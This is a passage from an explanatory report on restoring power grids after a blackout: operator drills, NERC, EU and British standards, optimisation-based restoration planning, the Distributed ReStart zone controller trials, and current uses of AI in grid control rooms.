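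Much of the work is talking. The coordinator held conference calls in which companies reported what was holding them up, and kept a telephone line open for all of them. Companies sent in their tracking forms as they went, and the coordinator used these to update its picture of the grid and recommend which tie lines to close first. Some companies marked the restored lines on a wall map.

NERC's communications standard COM-002-4 sets a fixed routine for giving switching orders. An operator who wants a breaker closed names the substation, the breaker and the action. The person at the other end repeats the order back, and the operator confirms or corrects it before anyone touches the switch. The few extra seconds are worthwhile because closing one wrong breaker could connect a town to a generator that can't supply it. Drills let operators practise the routine with people they may never have spoken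 to before.

The organisers also prepare surprises, which they call injects. A transmission line is unavailable, a generator fails, a substation loses its battery or a field crew stops answering. Some scenarios include a cyberattack that leaves several companies without SCADA. The operators have to find another route or source of power.

At the end of a drill, the coordinator asks everyone what went wrong. After one drill, transmission operators reported problems with their black start plans, with the simulator and with coordination between companies. They are expected to correct the plans before the next exercise. FERC's account of the drill lists the kinds of problems but gives no figures for how long the steps took or how many mistakes the operators made.

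### What drills test poorly

Companies organise drills in ways that make it easy to leave out some of the hardest parts of a restart. The points below are inferences from how drills are organised and from past blackouts, because nobody appears to have compared the same operators' performance in a drill and in a real restart.

The standards overlook fatigue. They set no length for a drill and don't require a change of shift during one. Spain needed about 16 hours to restore its transmission grid, so people had to keep making careful decisions late into the night or hand over a half-restored grid to the next shift. An operator may know the plan thoroughly but never have had to explain the state of three unstable islands to a colleague who has just arrived.

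Organisers also schedule drills for when staff are available. A real blackout may come on a holiday weekend, with the most experienced person away and the mobile network failing. The extra engineers and field crews in the plan would have to find out they are needed, then travel to work without traffic lights.

Unknown damage is hard to simulate because the instructor knows which equipment works and has to decide beforehand what a crew will find at each substation, even if the operators aren't told. In a real restart, the crew may report something ambiguous, or inspect the line and miss the fault. Operators then have to decide how much to trust the report when nobody in the building knows whether it is right.

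Injects have a similar weakness, since someone has to think of each failure in advance. A drill can prepare operators to cope with a failed plant without revealing that the plant will fail. An instructor in South Australia could easily have announced that Quarantine had failed to start, which would have been good practice in finding another source. But a simulator that copied the successful test procedure would have shown the plant starting normally.

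Some of these gaps would be easy to close, for example by keeping the scenario secret from everyone who takes part. Others are inherent in the method, because no company will deliberately black out a city to see how its operators behave.

### Nobody collects the results

In 2010, FERC proposed that NERC collect data on how transmission operators and reliability coordinators performed in restoration drills, partly to learn what affected staff performance. The data could also have shown which plans worked and which training methods were best.

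The industry opposed this. NERC pointed out that companies already held a formal debriefing after each required drill, and it doubted that a database would add much. Others thought the burden was too great or wanted experience with the new rules first. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the US north-west, feared that details of restoration plans could reach people who would misuse them.

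The security concern is serious, but NERC could have published averages without naming companies or routes. FERC wasn't persuaded that debriefings were enough, because the lessons might not reach other companies that could use them. But it postponed the proposal until the industry had some experience with the standards. The 2017 versions contain no such requirement.

EOP-005-3 requires performance records for black start units but not for operators. After testing a unit, the plant must record how long it took to start and any requirement it failed to meet. To prove that it has trained its control room operators, a company need only produce the training material. A regulator could therefore use the test records to see whether a unit was getting slower over the years, but the compliance records wouldn't show whether operators' restoration skills were declining.

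### Europe and Britain

The European Union's network code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, sets similar intervals. Plants that provide black start must test it at least every three years, and grid companies must review their restoration plans with computer simulations at least every five years. The investigators of the Iberian blackout therefore asked for more realistic tests rather than more frequent ones.

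The European code is more specific about who is in charge. When the grid has split into several live regions, the grid companies in each region appoint a frequency leader to manage frequency there. A resynchronisation leader directs the joining of two regions. Deciding these roles in advance should prevent two control rooms from correcting the same frequency error at once, if they have practised together.

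A separate regulation, the 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation, covers operator training. It requires supervised work in the control room and training in a simulated one. Operators need a certificate, as in North America.

Great Britain regulates how quickly power must be restored. A 2021 government standard requires NESO to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. NESO must have this capability by 31 December 2026. The regional condition is demanding because NESO can't offset a slow restart in northern Scotland with a fast one in London.

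A target of this kind gives the organisation a reason to fix whatever is slowing the restart, such as a shortage of black start units, weak batteries or too few trained people. It is also harder to check than a training record, because NESO can only estimate its recovery time with a model. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly operators decide, how often they make mistakes and how many crews turn up. Meeting the standard on 31 December will mean that the modelled restart is fast enough, which is weaker evidence than a real restart, though probably the best available.

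### Whether operators must be able to manage without software

EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3 don't mention software that helps operators decide what to do in a restart. They don't require companies to own any, or operators to show that they could manage a restart without it.

The duty can reasonably be read as implied, because EOP-005-3 requires a transmission operator to implement its plan after a blackout as well as write one. If the software failed during a blackout and the operators couldn't continue, the company wouldn't be implementing its plan and would presumably be in breach. But the breach would become apparent only after the blackout, because no requirement makes the company find out beforehand whether its operators could continue without the software.

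The standards leave room for human judgment. An earlier version required companies to use their restoration strategies if they couldn't carry out the plan as expected. NERC removed that sentence as redundant in 2017 but explained that operators could still depart from a failing plan if its strategies allowed this. It also removed, as redundant, a phrase saying that the yearly training was meant "to assure the proper execution" of the plan. Operators may therefore improvise, but the standards don't require anyone to check that they can.

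PER-005-2 is the closest to a test of ability, because it requires companies to verify that operators can perform their assigned tasks. But each company writes its own list of tasks. If a company defined one task as building a cranking path with planning software, an operator could pass by following the software's advice.

Other rules protect the tools. North American companies must have a backup for their main control centre and test it every year, for at least two hours in the version of the standard that FERC's reviewers examined. The European code requires grid companies to keep their critical control room tools running for at least 24 hours without outside power. Both rules are valuable because they make operators less likely to lose their software, but neither prepares operators for a restart in which they have lost it or can't trust its output. The British standard doesn't distinguish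 between demand that people restore with software and demand they restore without it.

A North American company could therefore teach all its operators to use restoration planning software, leave it switched on in every drill and still comply with every standard described here. Some companies do hold drills in which SCADA fails, and FERC recommended in its 2017 review of restarting without SCADA that restoration training include the loss of SCADA, but the standards don't require it.

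## Software that plans or carries out a restoration

The order of a restart matters because the first generators are small, so power sent to one place isn't available anywhere else. Restoration planning software searches for the best order, and some programs also control generators and switches themselves. Both kinds work in tests, but nearly all the evidence comes from small model grids or from networks that engineers isolated for a trial.

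### The problem in mathematical form

A planning program divides the restart into time steps, often of a minute or two. At each step, every generator, line and load block has a variable u, which is 1 if the component is live and 0 if it is dead. These variables show when each unit starts, each line goes live and each group of customers gets power back. Other variables, which can take any value within a range, hold each generator's output and each line's flow.

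The program also needs an objective, a number that measures how good a plan is. Virginillo and colleagues maximise the energy delivered to customers,

Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> P<sub>d</sub> u<sub>d,t</sub> Δt

where P<sub>d</sub> is the demand of load block d and Δt is the length of a step. They leave out cost because electricity markets wouldn't normally be running. Other planners minimise the time until everything is back. Zou, Nikzad and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*, maximise a weighted count of live components. They give generators much more weight than customers, since an early generator speeds up everything after it.

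The constraints exclude plans that the grid couldn't follow:

- In every step, the running generators must supply the connected customers and the start-up power of any plant that is still starting.
- A line can go live only if one of its ends is already live, and a plant can start only once power has reached it.
- A starting plant first consumes power, then raises its output to a stable minimum. Only after that can the operator adjust it freely.
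- A hot steam plant has to get power before a deadline or wait many hours.
- Voltage and frequency must stay within limits.

Both models also require everything to stay connected once it is live. This makes the search easier, but operators occasionally have to disconnect something to save an island.

Mathematicians call this a mixed-integer problem because some variables must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1) while others can vary continuously. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Even the 20 components in Virginillo and colleagues' small model could be switched on in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. Solvers therefore use branch and bound. They first let the on/off variables take fractions, such as a line that is 0.4 live. This makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on how good any real plan could be. They then create two smaller problems, one with a variable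 fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and repeat. If the upper limit for one branch is worse than a complete plan already found, they discard that branch.

Virginillo and colleagues tested the solver on a version with 17 components and ten switching steps. They listed all 240,800 orders in which each component connects to something live, and the solver found a plan as good as the best on the list in 0.79 seconds. This proves that the plan was the best for the model, but that result is useful only if the model resembles the grid.

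### Three plants and a deadline

Suppose a 40 MW hydro unit has just black-started. Plant B needs 8 MW to start and after an hour delivers 150 MW. Plant C needs 45 MW to start and after three hours delivers 500 MW. Plant C's boiler is still hot, so it must start within two hours or wait until hour 12.

The hydro unit is 5 MW too small to start C, so C has to wait for B. If s<sub>B</sub> and s<sub>C</sub> are the hours at which the two plants start,

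s<sub>C</sub> ≥ s<sub>B</sub> + 1

Since C must start by hour 2, B must start by hour 1. To express the choice between a hot start and a late one, the program adds an on/off variable z, which is 1 if C starts hot. For a 24-hour plan, the constraints are

s<sub>C</sub> ≤ 2 + 22(1 − z)

s<sub>C</sub> ≥ 12(1 − z)

C has to start between hours 0 and 2 if z = 1, and between hours 12 and 24 if z = 0.

An operator who wants to help customers immediately might give them all 40 MW and wait an hour and a half before starting B. The table compares this with starting B at once.

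| | Start B at once | Start B after 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Power for customers in the first hour | 32 MW | 40 MW |
| B delivers power | Hour 1 | Hour 2.5 |
| C starts | Hour 1 | Hour 12 |
| C delivers power | Hour 4 | Hour 15 |
| Energy available to customers in 24 hours | 14,267 MWh | 8,542 MWh |

The delay gives customers 8 MWh more in the first hour but deprives them of more than 5,700 MWh over the day. An operator who knows the plants would see this without a computer. It would be much harder to see with 40 plants, several possible routes to each and a different deadline for every boiler. Optimisation should help most in cases like that.

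These figures treat all the capacity as usable. A real operator would keep some in reserve and start C's motors a few at a time, because 45 MW is almost a quarter of the 190 MW then running.

The plan also depends on the switching and start-up times in the model. If the operator begins at once, but switching the line to B takes 50 minutes and B takes 75 minutes to start, C could start no earlier than two hours and five minutes after the hydro unit. Missing the two-hour limit by five minutes would delay C by nearly ten hours. If the model had used instant switching and a one-hour start for B, the program would have shown a full hour to spare.

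### From expert systems to planning tools

In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers tried to store operators' knowledge in expert systems, programs that apply a large set of if-then rules. For example, a rule might recommend connecting a reactor if an unloaded line's voltage is too high. An expert system can list the rules behind its advice, which makes the advice easy to check. However, it can't give useful advice in a situation its rules don't cover, and somebody has to revise the rules as the grid changes. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2020) add in *Advanced Techniques of Power System Restoration and Practical Applications in Transmission Grids* that these systems need specialised software, which takes up operators' time during a restoration.

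Other researchers used search methods that improve a set of candidate plans by trial and error. Virginillo and colleagues cite one developed to optimise Taiwan's restoration plan. These methods often work better on large grids than branch and bound does, but they can't guarantee the best plan.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, has built tools for grid companies. Planners can use EPRI's Optimal Blackstart Capability software to assess whether they have enough black start units and where to add more. A second tool, the System Restoration Navigator, computes the best cranking path from a black start unit to another plant or an important load. It is meant mainly for engineers who write restoration plans, but operators can use it too.

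The Navigator calculates the steady conditions after each switching step but ignores the first moments, when a surge can trip a relay. In *Online Decision Support Framework for Power System Restoration*, Cordova, Hooshyar and colleagues (2021) tested one remedy, which was to run the Navigator's plan through a simulator that models events lasting a few millionths of a second. The plan was a 12-step route from one generator to another on a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect).

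The simulator revealed voltage effects that the Navigator couldn't. When one 345-kilovolt line was energised from one end, the voltage at the other end rose above 400 kilovolts. Starting a motor at the second plant disturbed the black start unit's voltage for about seven seconds. Cordova and colleagues had to enter the blackout into the Navigator by hand, and had not yet built the link that would let it revise a plan after a bad result. Their framework was therefore a good way to check a plan before a blackout, but wasn't yet ready to advise an operator during one.

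### Planning with a limit on the lowest frequency

A plan that satisfies every constraint on power can still make the frequency fall too low, so operators use fixed limits such as PJM's 5% rule. Zou and colleagues replaced the rule with a calculation of the frequency's lowest point, or nadir.

A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that after an operator connects a block of ΔP megawatts, the turbines increase their power at a steady R megawatts per second. Frequency falls until they catch up, which takes ΔP/R seconds. If the generators have a total rating S and inertia constant H, the largest safe block is

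ΔP = √(4HSRd)

where d is the largest permitted drop as a fraction of normal frequency. For a 200 MVA unit with an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a permitted drop of 1 hertz in 50, the answer is 16 MW if the turbine adds 4 MW per second. If it adds only 1 MW per second, the answer is 8 MW. The 5% rule gives 10 MW in both cases, so it is too cautious for the faster turbine and too generous for the slower one. Zou and colleagues' full formula also includes the delays inside a steam turbine and the help that a battery can give.

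This limit changes whenever another generator joins, which makes the full problem too hard to solve directly on a large grid. Zou and colleagues instead calculate the limit for the generators already committed, solve the problem for the next several steps, keep only the first step, and repeat the process.

They tested the method on a modified nine-bus model with three generators and load blocks of 3 to 16 MW, taking one action every two minutes. They compared it with a plan that had no frequency limit and another that followed the 5% rule:

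| Plan | Largest frequency drop |
|---|---|
| No frequency limit | More than 3 Hz |
| 5% rule | About 2 Hz |
| Calculated limit of 1 Hz | Within 1 Hz |

The plan without a limit was the fastest in theory, but it would probably have tripped protective relays. The method's plan also stayed within 1 hertz in a more detailed simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to the 5% rule as people use it, because PJM combines the rule with advice on the lowest acceptable frequency. An operator who saw the first block cause a deep dip would also make the next one smaller.

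Adding a 10 MW battery cut the restoration time from 94 minutes to 50. A battery can change its output at the moment a block connects. If it goes from charging at 5 MW to discharging at 5 MW, for example, it makes up for 10 MW of new load. Frequency dipped slightly below the limit in a few places because the program only approximated the battery's effect. A planner could correct for this by setting a stricter limit.

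The program was given the size of every load and the start-up time of every plant in advance. It modelled a single undamaged island and left out cold load pickup, voltage and reactive power.

Virginillo and colleagues instead built the full movement of frequency into the optimisation. Their result is easier to check against detailed models, but it took 12.3 hours to compute on a desktop and covered only the first 12 minutes of switching on a nine-bus grid. That is acceptable for a plan that engineers write in advance, but too slow to help an operator whose black start unit has just failed. Faster computers would help, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the size of the grid.

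### Reinforcement learning and language models

A program trained by reinforcement learning does most of its computing before a blackout, by practising on simulated outages, so it can choose each action almost immediately during a restoration. Zou and colleagues reviewed one such program for local networks and point out that it was fast but lacked the explicit frequency limits that a black start of the transmission grid would need.

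*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning programs with a system built on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. The test networks had 33, 69 and 118 buses. In each simulated outage, a program could reconnect a load, repair a line, close a switch to a neighbouring line or start a local generator, with a limit of either 10 or 15 actions in total.

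The language model plans the restoration but doesn't control the network directly. Ordinary software first lists the possible actions and shortlists the most promising. Several copies of the model then work as agents, each with its own instructions. One suggests priorities, and another writes four to six short plans. A conventional program simulates each plan and checks its voltages and line loadings, and then a third agent chooses one. The system carries out the first action of the chosen plan and starts again. Another agent writes an explanation for the operator, and the system uses a memory of recent successes and failures in later decisions.

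Chowdhury and Li also tested Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. They tested every method on the same 25 outages on each network. Each score below is the load restored in ten actions, weighted by importance.

| Network | Language-model agents | Tree search | Actor-critic learning | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
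| 33 buses | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.02 | 1.94 |
| 69 buses | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.39 | 2.24 |
| 118 buses | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.18 | 1.98 |

The agents restored the most weighted load in every setting. Their lead over tree search was 3% on the smallest network and 31% on the largest, but with 15 actions it was only 3 to 7% on all three networks. The large lead may therefore be due more to tree search performing poorly under a short limit than to the agents' ability.

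The agents' much bigger lead over reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. The learning programs trained on only 200 outages per network. On the 69-bus network, the deep Q-learning program restored less load with 15 actions than with ten, although a competent planner should never do worse with more actions. Chowdhury and Li didn't compare any of the methods with a mixed-integer solver, so the results don't show how far the agents' plans were from the best possible one.

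Dividing the work between agents seemed to help. Chowdhury and Li gave the whole task to a single agent with the same shortlist and checks. The team of agents restored about 26% more weighted load on average than the single agent, but cost roughly 42 cents per outage, compared with 17 cents.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than cost. The team averaged 26 minutes per outage. On the largest network, it took 48 minutes to complete 15 actions, more than three minutes each. That pace might be tolerable when crews have to drive to each switch, but it is far too slow for balancing a small island.

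The agents also received information that operators often lack after a blackout: which lines had failed, how much power each load would draw and which loads were critical. A newer language model might plan better or faster, but it would still need this information. The simulation checked steady voltages and flows but not frequency, and each network had a power source to reconnect to. The agents' language model ran through OpenAI's online service, so a control room using the same arrangement would need a working outside connection.

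The explanations may be more valuable to an operator than the extra few per cent of load. In one example, the system recommended reconnecting a particular load because the plan restored a critical customer without overloading any line, while the alternatives restored less. The operator could check each of these reasons. But Chowdhury and Li didn't test the explanations on operators, so it is unknown whether the explanations help operators catch a bad recommendation or make operators more likely to accept one.

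### From a plan to a closed breaker

All of these programs produce a list of actions, but on a real grid somebody then has to close the breakers, watch what happens and decide whether to continue. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has developed an optimiser for black starts, and an expert quoted in Sandia Lab News said the operator "still has to work that restoration solution against the grid" to see whether it responds as expected.

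Some local networks already restore customers without waiting for an operator. When a tree falls on a line, sensors locate the fault and switches on either side open to isolate it. Another switch then connects the healthy part beyond the fault to a neighbouring line. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* lists fast fault location and isolation among the systems that reduce the effect of outages.

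This automation works because the neighbouring line is live and connected to a strong grid. After a total blackout, the switches have no live line to switch to. If they stayed active during a restart, they could connect more customers than a small generator can supply, so operators would probably need to disable them until the grid was strong again.

### The zone controller in Distributed ReStart

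The British project Distributed ReStart built a controller to run a newly started island, which is a much harder task. NESO, the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI wanted to find out whether small local generators could restart the grid in place of large power stations. Their plan divides the local network into restoration zones, each with an "anchor" generator that starts first and sets the voltage and frequency. Batteries, wind farms and other local plants then support it.

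Restarting from many small plants creates more work for control room staff. A member of the project's advisory panel told Utility Week that "you could easily overwhelm distribution control room staff" with the number of plants and the amount of information. The islands are also smaller and less stable than those built around a large power station. The partners therefore added automation, in the form of a prototype zone controller built by GE Digital.

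GE Digital's *DRZC Independent System Testing* (2023) describes how the controller works. It updates its measurements and decisions every 20 milliseconds and has four main tasks:

- Fast balancing responds to a sudden change in frequency. The controller estimates how much power is missing or surplus and immediately adjusts a battery or a load bank, a device that can draw a chosen amount of power.
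- Slow balancing moves other generators so that the anchor and the battery keep some room to respond in either direction.
- Priming prepares the island for a large load block by shifting generators and batteries to the best starting point.
- Resynchronising matches the island's frequency to that of the live grid before they connect.

Nobody could do the fast balancing by hand. The other tasks are closer to what operators practise in drills, although the operators would have to coordinate many more plants than usual.

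GE Digital first connected the real controller to a simulated network, where it received measurements and sent commands as it would on a real grid. NESO, then called National Grid ESO, reported in April 2022 that these tests covered every stage from starting the anchor to resynchronising. A separate laboratory then added delays to the communication links. According to National Grid ESO's slides on the laboratory's first test, a delay of 11 milliseconds or more would break the link between the controller and the field equipment, leaving the controller unable to act.

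Engineers found the cause and changed the communication settings. When they then added a delay of 60 milliseconds to each leg of the link, the data dropped briefly but otherwise kept flowing. The original fault would have been easy to miss in an office test with short cables, and it could have disabled the controller in a real blackout.

The project also ran three trials on real networks. In two of them, engineers started parts of the network from hydro generators at Galloway and from the biomass plant at Chapelcross, without using the zone controller. In the third, at Redhouse in June 2023, they first restored the network manually, using a grid-forming battery as the anchor, then repeated the restoration under the controller.

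According to NESO's *Closedown Report* (2023), the Redhouse trial showed that the controller could work fully automatically while control room engineers directed it. The battery energised equipment at 33 and 132 kilovolts. The test network also included a 3 MVA solar farm and, according to National Grid ESO's slides, a 5 MVA load bank. The trial is the strongest evidence so far that software can run a restarted island, because the battery, transformers and communication links were real.

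But the trial used a load bank, whose demand engineers set, instead of real customers, so the controller didn't have to deal with cold load pickup or unseen rooftop solar. The engineers also knew the condition of the network beforehand and could choose when to begin. The trial showed that the controller could balance a small island under good conditions, but it didn't test joining several zones or running the controller with half its measurements missing.

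NESO recommends that at least two control engineers manage each zone, even with the controller. It warns that a company with several zones may need more staff or have to choose which zone to restore first. It also recommends that local network companies train their staff at least once a year, both on the controller itself and on how to control frequency without it, since the staff are the backup if the automation fails. Controlling frequency would be a new skill for most of them, because distribution companies don't normally do it.

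The first contracts open to small generators were due to begin around 2025. TNEI's *Distributed ReStart* says Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used the project's results to require the approach as part of normal practice from 2026. This puts the general method into use, but it isn't evidence that a zone controller has restored power to customers after a blackout.

### From a model grid to a real blackout

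A computed plan can be optimal in its model and still fail on the grid if the model omits an effect such as the inrush current at Quarantine. A more detailed model would help, but it slows the optimisation, as the 12.3-hour calculation shows. Engineers can partly avoid this slowdown by using a simple model to find a plan and a detailed one to check it, as EPRI did.

Load is probably the hardest part to model. Both nine-bus studies treat each block of load as a fixed number of megawatts. Machine learning can forecast demand well on ordinary days, but *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* warns that such models may do badly in situations absent from their data. Most grid companies have no records, for example, of a city that has been without power for ten hours on a cold night.

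Virginillo and colleagues, who include an engineer at the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, also criticise research that relies on uncertain wind and solar power early in a restart. They argue that a grid company would avoid the risk even if the expected result were better. During the Iberian restoration, the authorities allowed renewable generation only once the restart was well advanced. An optimiser that maximises the average energy served could choose a plan that is slightly faster on average but more likely to end in a second collapse.

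The planning programs described here begin with a complete list of what is live, dead or damaged, but when measurements are missing, operators can spend the first hours putting that list together. A program could instead plan for several possibilities, or recommend sending a crew to the substation whose condition matters most. Such a program would be useful to operators and would need much less certainty than one that issues a full sequence of commands.

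Restoration also requires organisations to coordinate. An optimiser can include a travel time for each crew, but people have to find out that a phone line is down or that a plant manager doubts the plant will start, and then enter that information. The plan won't reflect anything that changes after their last update.

No published account appears to describe an optimiser, a learning program or a language model guiding the restoration of a national grid. Virginillo and colleagues write that grid companies usually rely on rules of thumb and careful simulations of routes already chosen, and that advanced optimisation tools remain uncommon. They cite a 2017 survey, so use may have grown since. Grid companies also keep much of their restoration planning confidential, and some may have used software to write the plans that their operators later followed. Still, the reported successes of these tools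 in restarting a grid all come from simulations and trials.

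## What AI does in grid control rooms today

Computers took over most of the second-by-second work of running a grid long before grid companies used machine learning. The companies have since added AI mainly to forecast and to advise. During a restart, operators take back some of the tasks that were automated first, and they have little need for some of the newest tools.

### Balancing and dispatch before AI

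When frequency changes, governors respond first but leave a small error. A central program called automatic generation control removes it by sending corrections to power stations every few seconds. In North America the program works from the area control error,

ACE = (E<sub>actual</sub> − E<sub>planned</sub>) − 10B(f<sub>actual</sub> − f<sub>planned</sub>)

where E is the area's net export in megawatts and f is the frequency. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that expresses how much the area should help when frequency drifts, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. The full formula also corrects for metering errors.

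Suppose an area with a bias of −100 planned to export 500 MW but is exporting 480 MW, and frequency is 0.02 hertz low. The error is −20 − 20 = −40 MW, so the program signals the area's generators to produce 40 MW more. Of that, 20 MW restores the planned export and 20 MW helps raise the frequency of the whole grid.

Operators have to do this by hand during a restart, though nobody could do it all day on a large grid. In April 2025, Spanish operators worked without their shared automatic control for more than 11 hours. An island has no exports, so only the frequency part of the formula applies. An operator who watches the frequency and telephones a power station does the same calculation more slowly.

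A second program decides how much each plant should produce over the next few minutes. This is an optimal power flow problem. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, write its objective as

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>i</sub>(P<sub>i</sub>)

where P<sub>i</sub> is the output of generator i and C<sub>i</sub> is its cost. The solution must meet demand and respect the limits on voltages, line flows and each generator's output. It must also respect ramp limits, which cap how far a plant can move between one dispatch and the next.

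Suppose the next megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.05P dollars from plant A and 30 + 0.05P dollars from plant B, where P is the plant's current output in MW. The cheapest way to meet demand of 600 MW is 400 MW from A and 200 MW from B, because the next unit then costs $40 at either plant. If demand rises to 640 MW, the cheapest split is 420 and 220. But if A can add only 10 MW in the time available, the program has to use 410 and 230 instead.

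During a restart, operators no longer choose plants by cost, but they still have to work within each plant's ramp limit, which is how fast it can change its output. They must know how quickly a plant will actually respond when its staff get an order, and one way to learn this is to give such orders and watch what happens. Automatic dispatch probably took away much of that practice decades ago. A study comparing operators before and after the arrival of AI would therefore start with people who already seldom balance a grid by hand.

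### Forecasting

Forecasting is the best-established use of AI in running a grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of its own tools and plans, describes two forecasts in use. One predicts how much energy the batteries in Texas will have stored. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers such as cryptocurrency mines that can change their consumption quickly.

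Stored energy matters because a battery's power rating doesn't show how long it can supply that power. A 100 MW battery with 20 MWh left can run at full power for only 12 minutes.

Both tools update every hour. They forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The tool averages predictions from seven machine learning models. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a neural network designed for sequences of data.

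Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles, reports that deep learning is already used to forecast load and weather. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, adds that utilities use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first. She reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

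Control rooms used AI for forecasting first, perhaps partly because forecasts are easier to check than recommendations. A company can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's demand. Checking a recommendation is much harder because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had chosen something else.

An operator who relies on these tools estimates ordinary demand less often. This should do little harm in a restart. The operator can start from a district's usual demand, which is in the records, but then has to judge how much larger the load will be after hours without power. Battery forecasts learned from normal trading days would be even less useful, because the operator would need to know how much energy the battery holds now and could get that from a reading at the plant.

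### Filtering alarms and finding bad data

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on machine learning in network operation. The group's technical brochure, completed in 2024, discusses problems that AI could help with, including data overload and the growing mental load on operators. A program might group a hundred alarms from one fault into a single message, or flag a measurement that can't be right.

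ERCOT's closest example of AI in the control room is a tool that checks market prices for errors. Most of its price anomalies come from faulty data entering the dispatch program. The existing checks use fixed rules, take a lot of time, and could miss some errors for more than six months. The new tool, which would replace them, combines machine learning with statistical tests such as the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and its average. If a price averages $30 with a standard deviation of $5, a price of $60 has a z-score of 6 and should be checked.

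The review lists anomaly detection among the techniques ERCOT had already deployed, but according to its detailed description, the new tool was still in development in August 2025. And it would relieve market analysts rather than the operators who switch lines.

Two other ideas in the review are closer to the operator's work. Machine learning could flag readings that don't fit an instrument's normal behavior. It could also trace an oscillation to its source, which might have helped in Spain, where the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before it collapsed. ERCOT lists both as possible uses but hasn't reported putting either into service.

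A restart depends heavily on judging which readings to trust. If software did this every day, operators would get less practice at noticing a voltage that looks wrong compared with those nearby. Software trained on a live grid might also judge readings poorly after a blackout, when nearly all of them are abnormal. It would have to distinguish a line that correctly reads zero from one whose instrument has lost power, and its training data might contain very few examples of either.

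### Answering questions

Language models could save operators from searching through procedures and several screens of data. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, runs a research project called eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer) on using a language model to support control room operators. NREL hasn't announced that any control room depends on it.

In August 2025, ERCOT thought similar uses of AI were promising but had no such tool in operation. One idea was to let staff ask a model about equipment, maintenance schedules or operating rules. A more ambitious version would combine SCADA readings with data from phasor measurement units, point out problems and recommend emergency actions such as disconnecting customers.

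According to the same review, language models had seen little specialised grid data, lacked built-in safeguards and didn't reliably follow the physics of a power system. Models have improved a great deal since then, so some of these problems may now matter less. But a better model doesn't fix missing or inconsistent data, and ERCOT says fixing its data should be its top priority. ERCOT also expects that NERC may have to revise definitions in its security standards before companies can properly use cloud computing for protected grid systems.

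The US Department of Energy is paying for more of this work through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the programme funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies for connecting new plants, and support operators in real time. These projects are at an early stage, so they are not yet among the tools that operators use on shift.

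Some AI work involving grid companies has little to do with the control room. In *Machine Learning Curves*, Walton (2026) describes ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working on machine learning for interconnection planning. Planners do that work long before a new plant or customer connects, so automating it doesn't reduce the practice that control room operators get.

A tool that answers questions mainly replaces looking things up. This would help in a restart, when the operator may need the black start procedure for a plant that nobody has called on for years. Recognising that the procedure no longer fits the grid is harder than finding it. Operators who have always asked for the relevant page may know less of the whole plan, though quick answers might also lead them to ask more questions and learn more.

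### Recommending actions

Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster write in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's, has already deployed an AI-based decision support tool called GridOptions in a control room. They say such tools are needed because the growth of wind and solar power brings more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and more information for operators to follow.

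Congestion means a line would carry more power than it safely can. Operators can ask one plant to produce less and another to produce more, or they can reroute power by changing the switching. Rerouting is often cheaper, but a large substation can be connected in many ways, and each changes the flow on lines elsewhere. Software can compare far more combinations than a person could in the time available.

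Viebahn and colleagues describe the present tools as "one-way assistance". The software supplies context and recommendations, but it doesn't work through the problem with the operator. They propose designs in which the operator and the software exchange information and refine a plan together, with different arrangements for urgent decisions and those that are hours away. Their study produces design guidelines, so it can't show whether such an interface would help operators make better choices or understand the network better.

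Whether operators work out switching plans themselves could be important for a restart. When an operator accepts the top item on the software's list, the software has done the search and the comparison. Having the operator propose a plan before the software checks it takes longer, which may be impractical on a busy afternoon, but the operator still has to think about how the network fits together.

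Explanations could help too. ERCOT describes several methods for making machine learning easier to understand. One, called SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Another gives counterfactuals, which show what would have to be different for the result to change. For instance, an operator might learn that the software would have chosen another route if a certain transformer had been in service, which the operator could check and perhaps remember. ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI in its own work partly because the results are hard to explain.

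Some proposed tools would replace older software and leave the operator's job largely unchanged. ERCOT already runs a program that searches for safe dispatch under possible failures. The calculation is slow, which limits how many cases the program can study in real time, and machine learning might speed it up. ERCOT also has a model that predicts the grid's inertia, and machine learning might correct its errors. Operators do neither calculation by hand now, so neither change would reduce their practice.

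### Acting without approval

Relays, governors and automatic generation control have acted without a person's approval for decades. A machine-learning controller would differ from these because it learns its rule from examples, and engineers can't simply read that rule. The clearest cases of such controllers for whole transmission grids are simulated.

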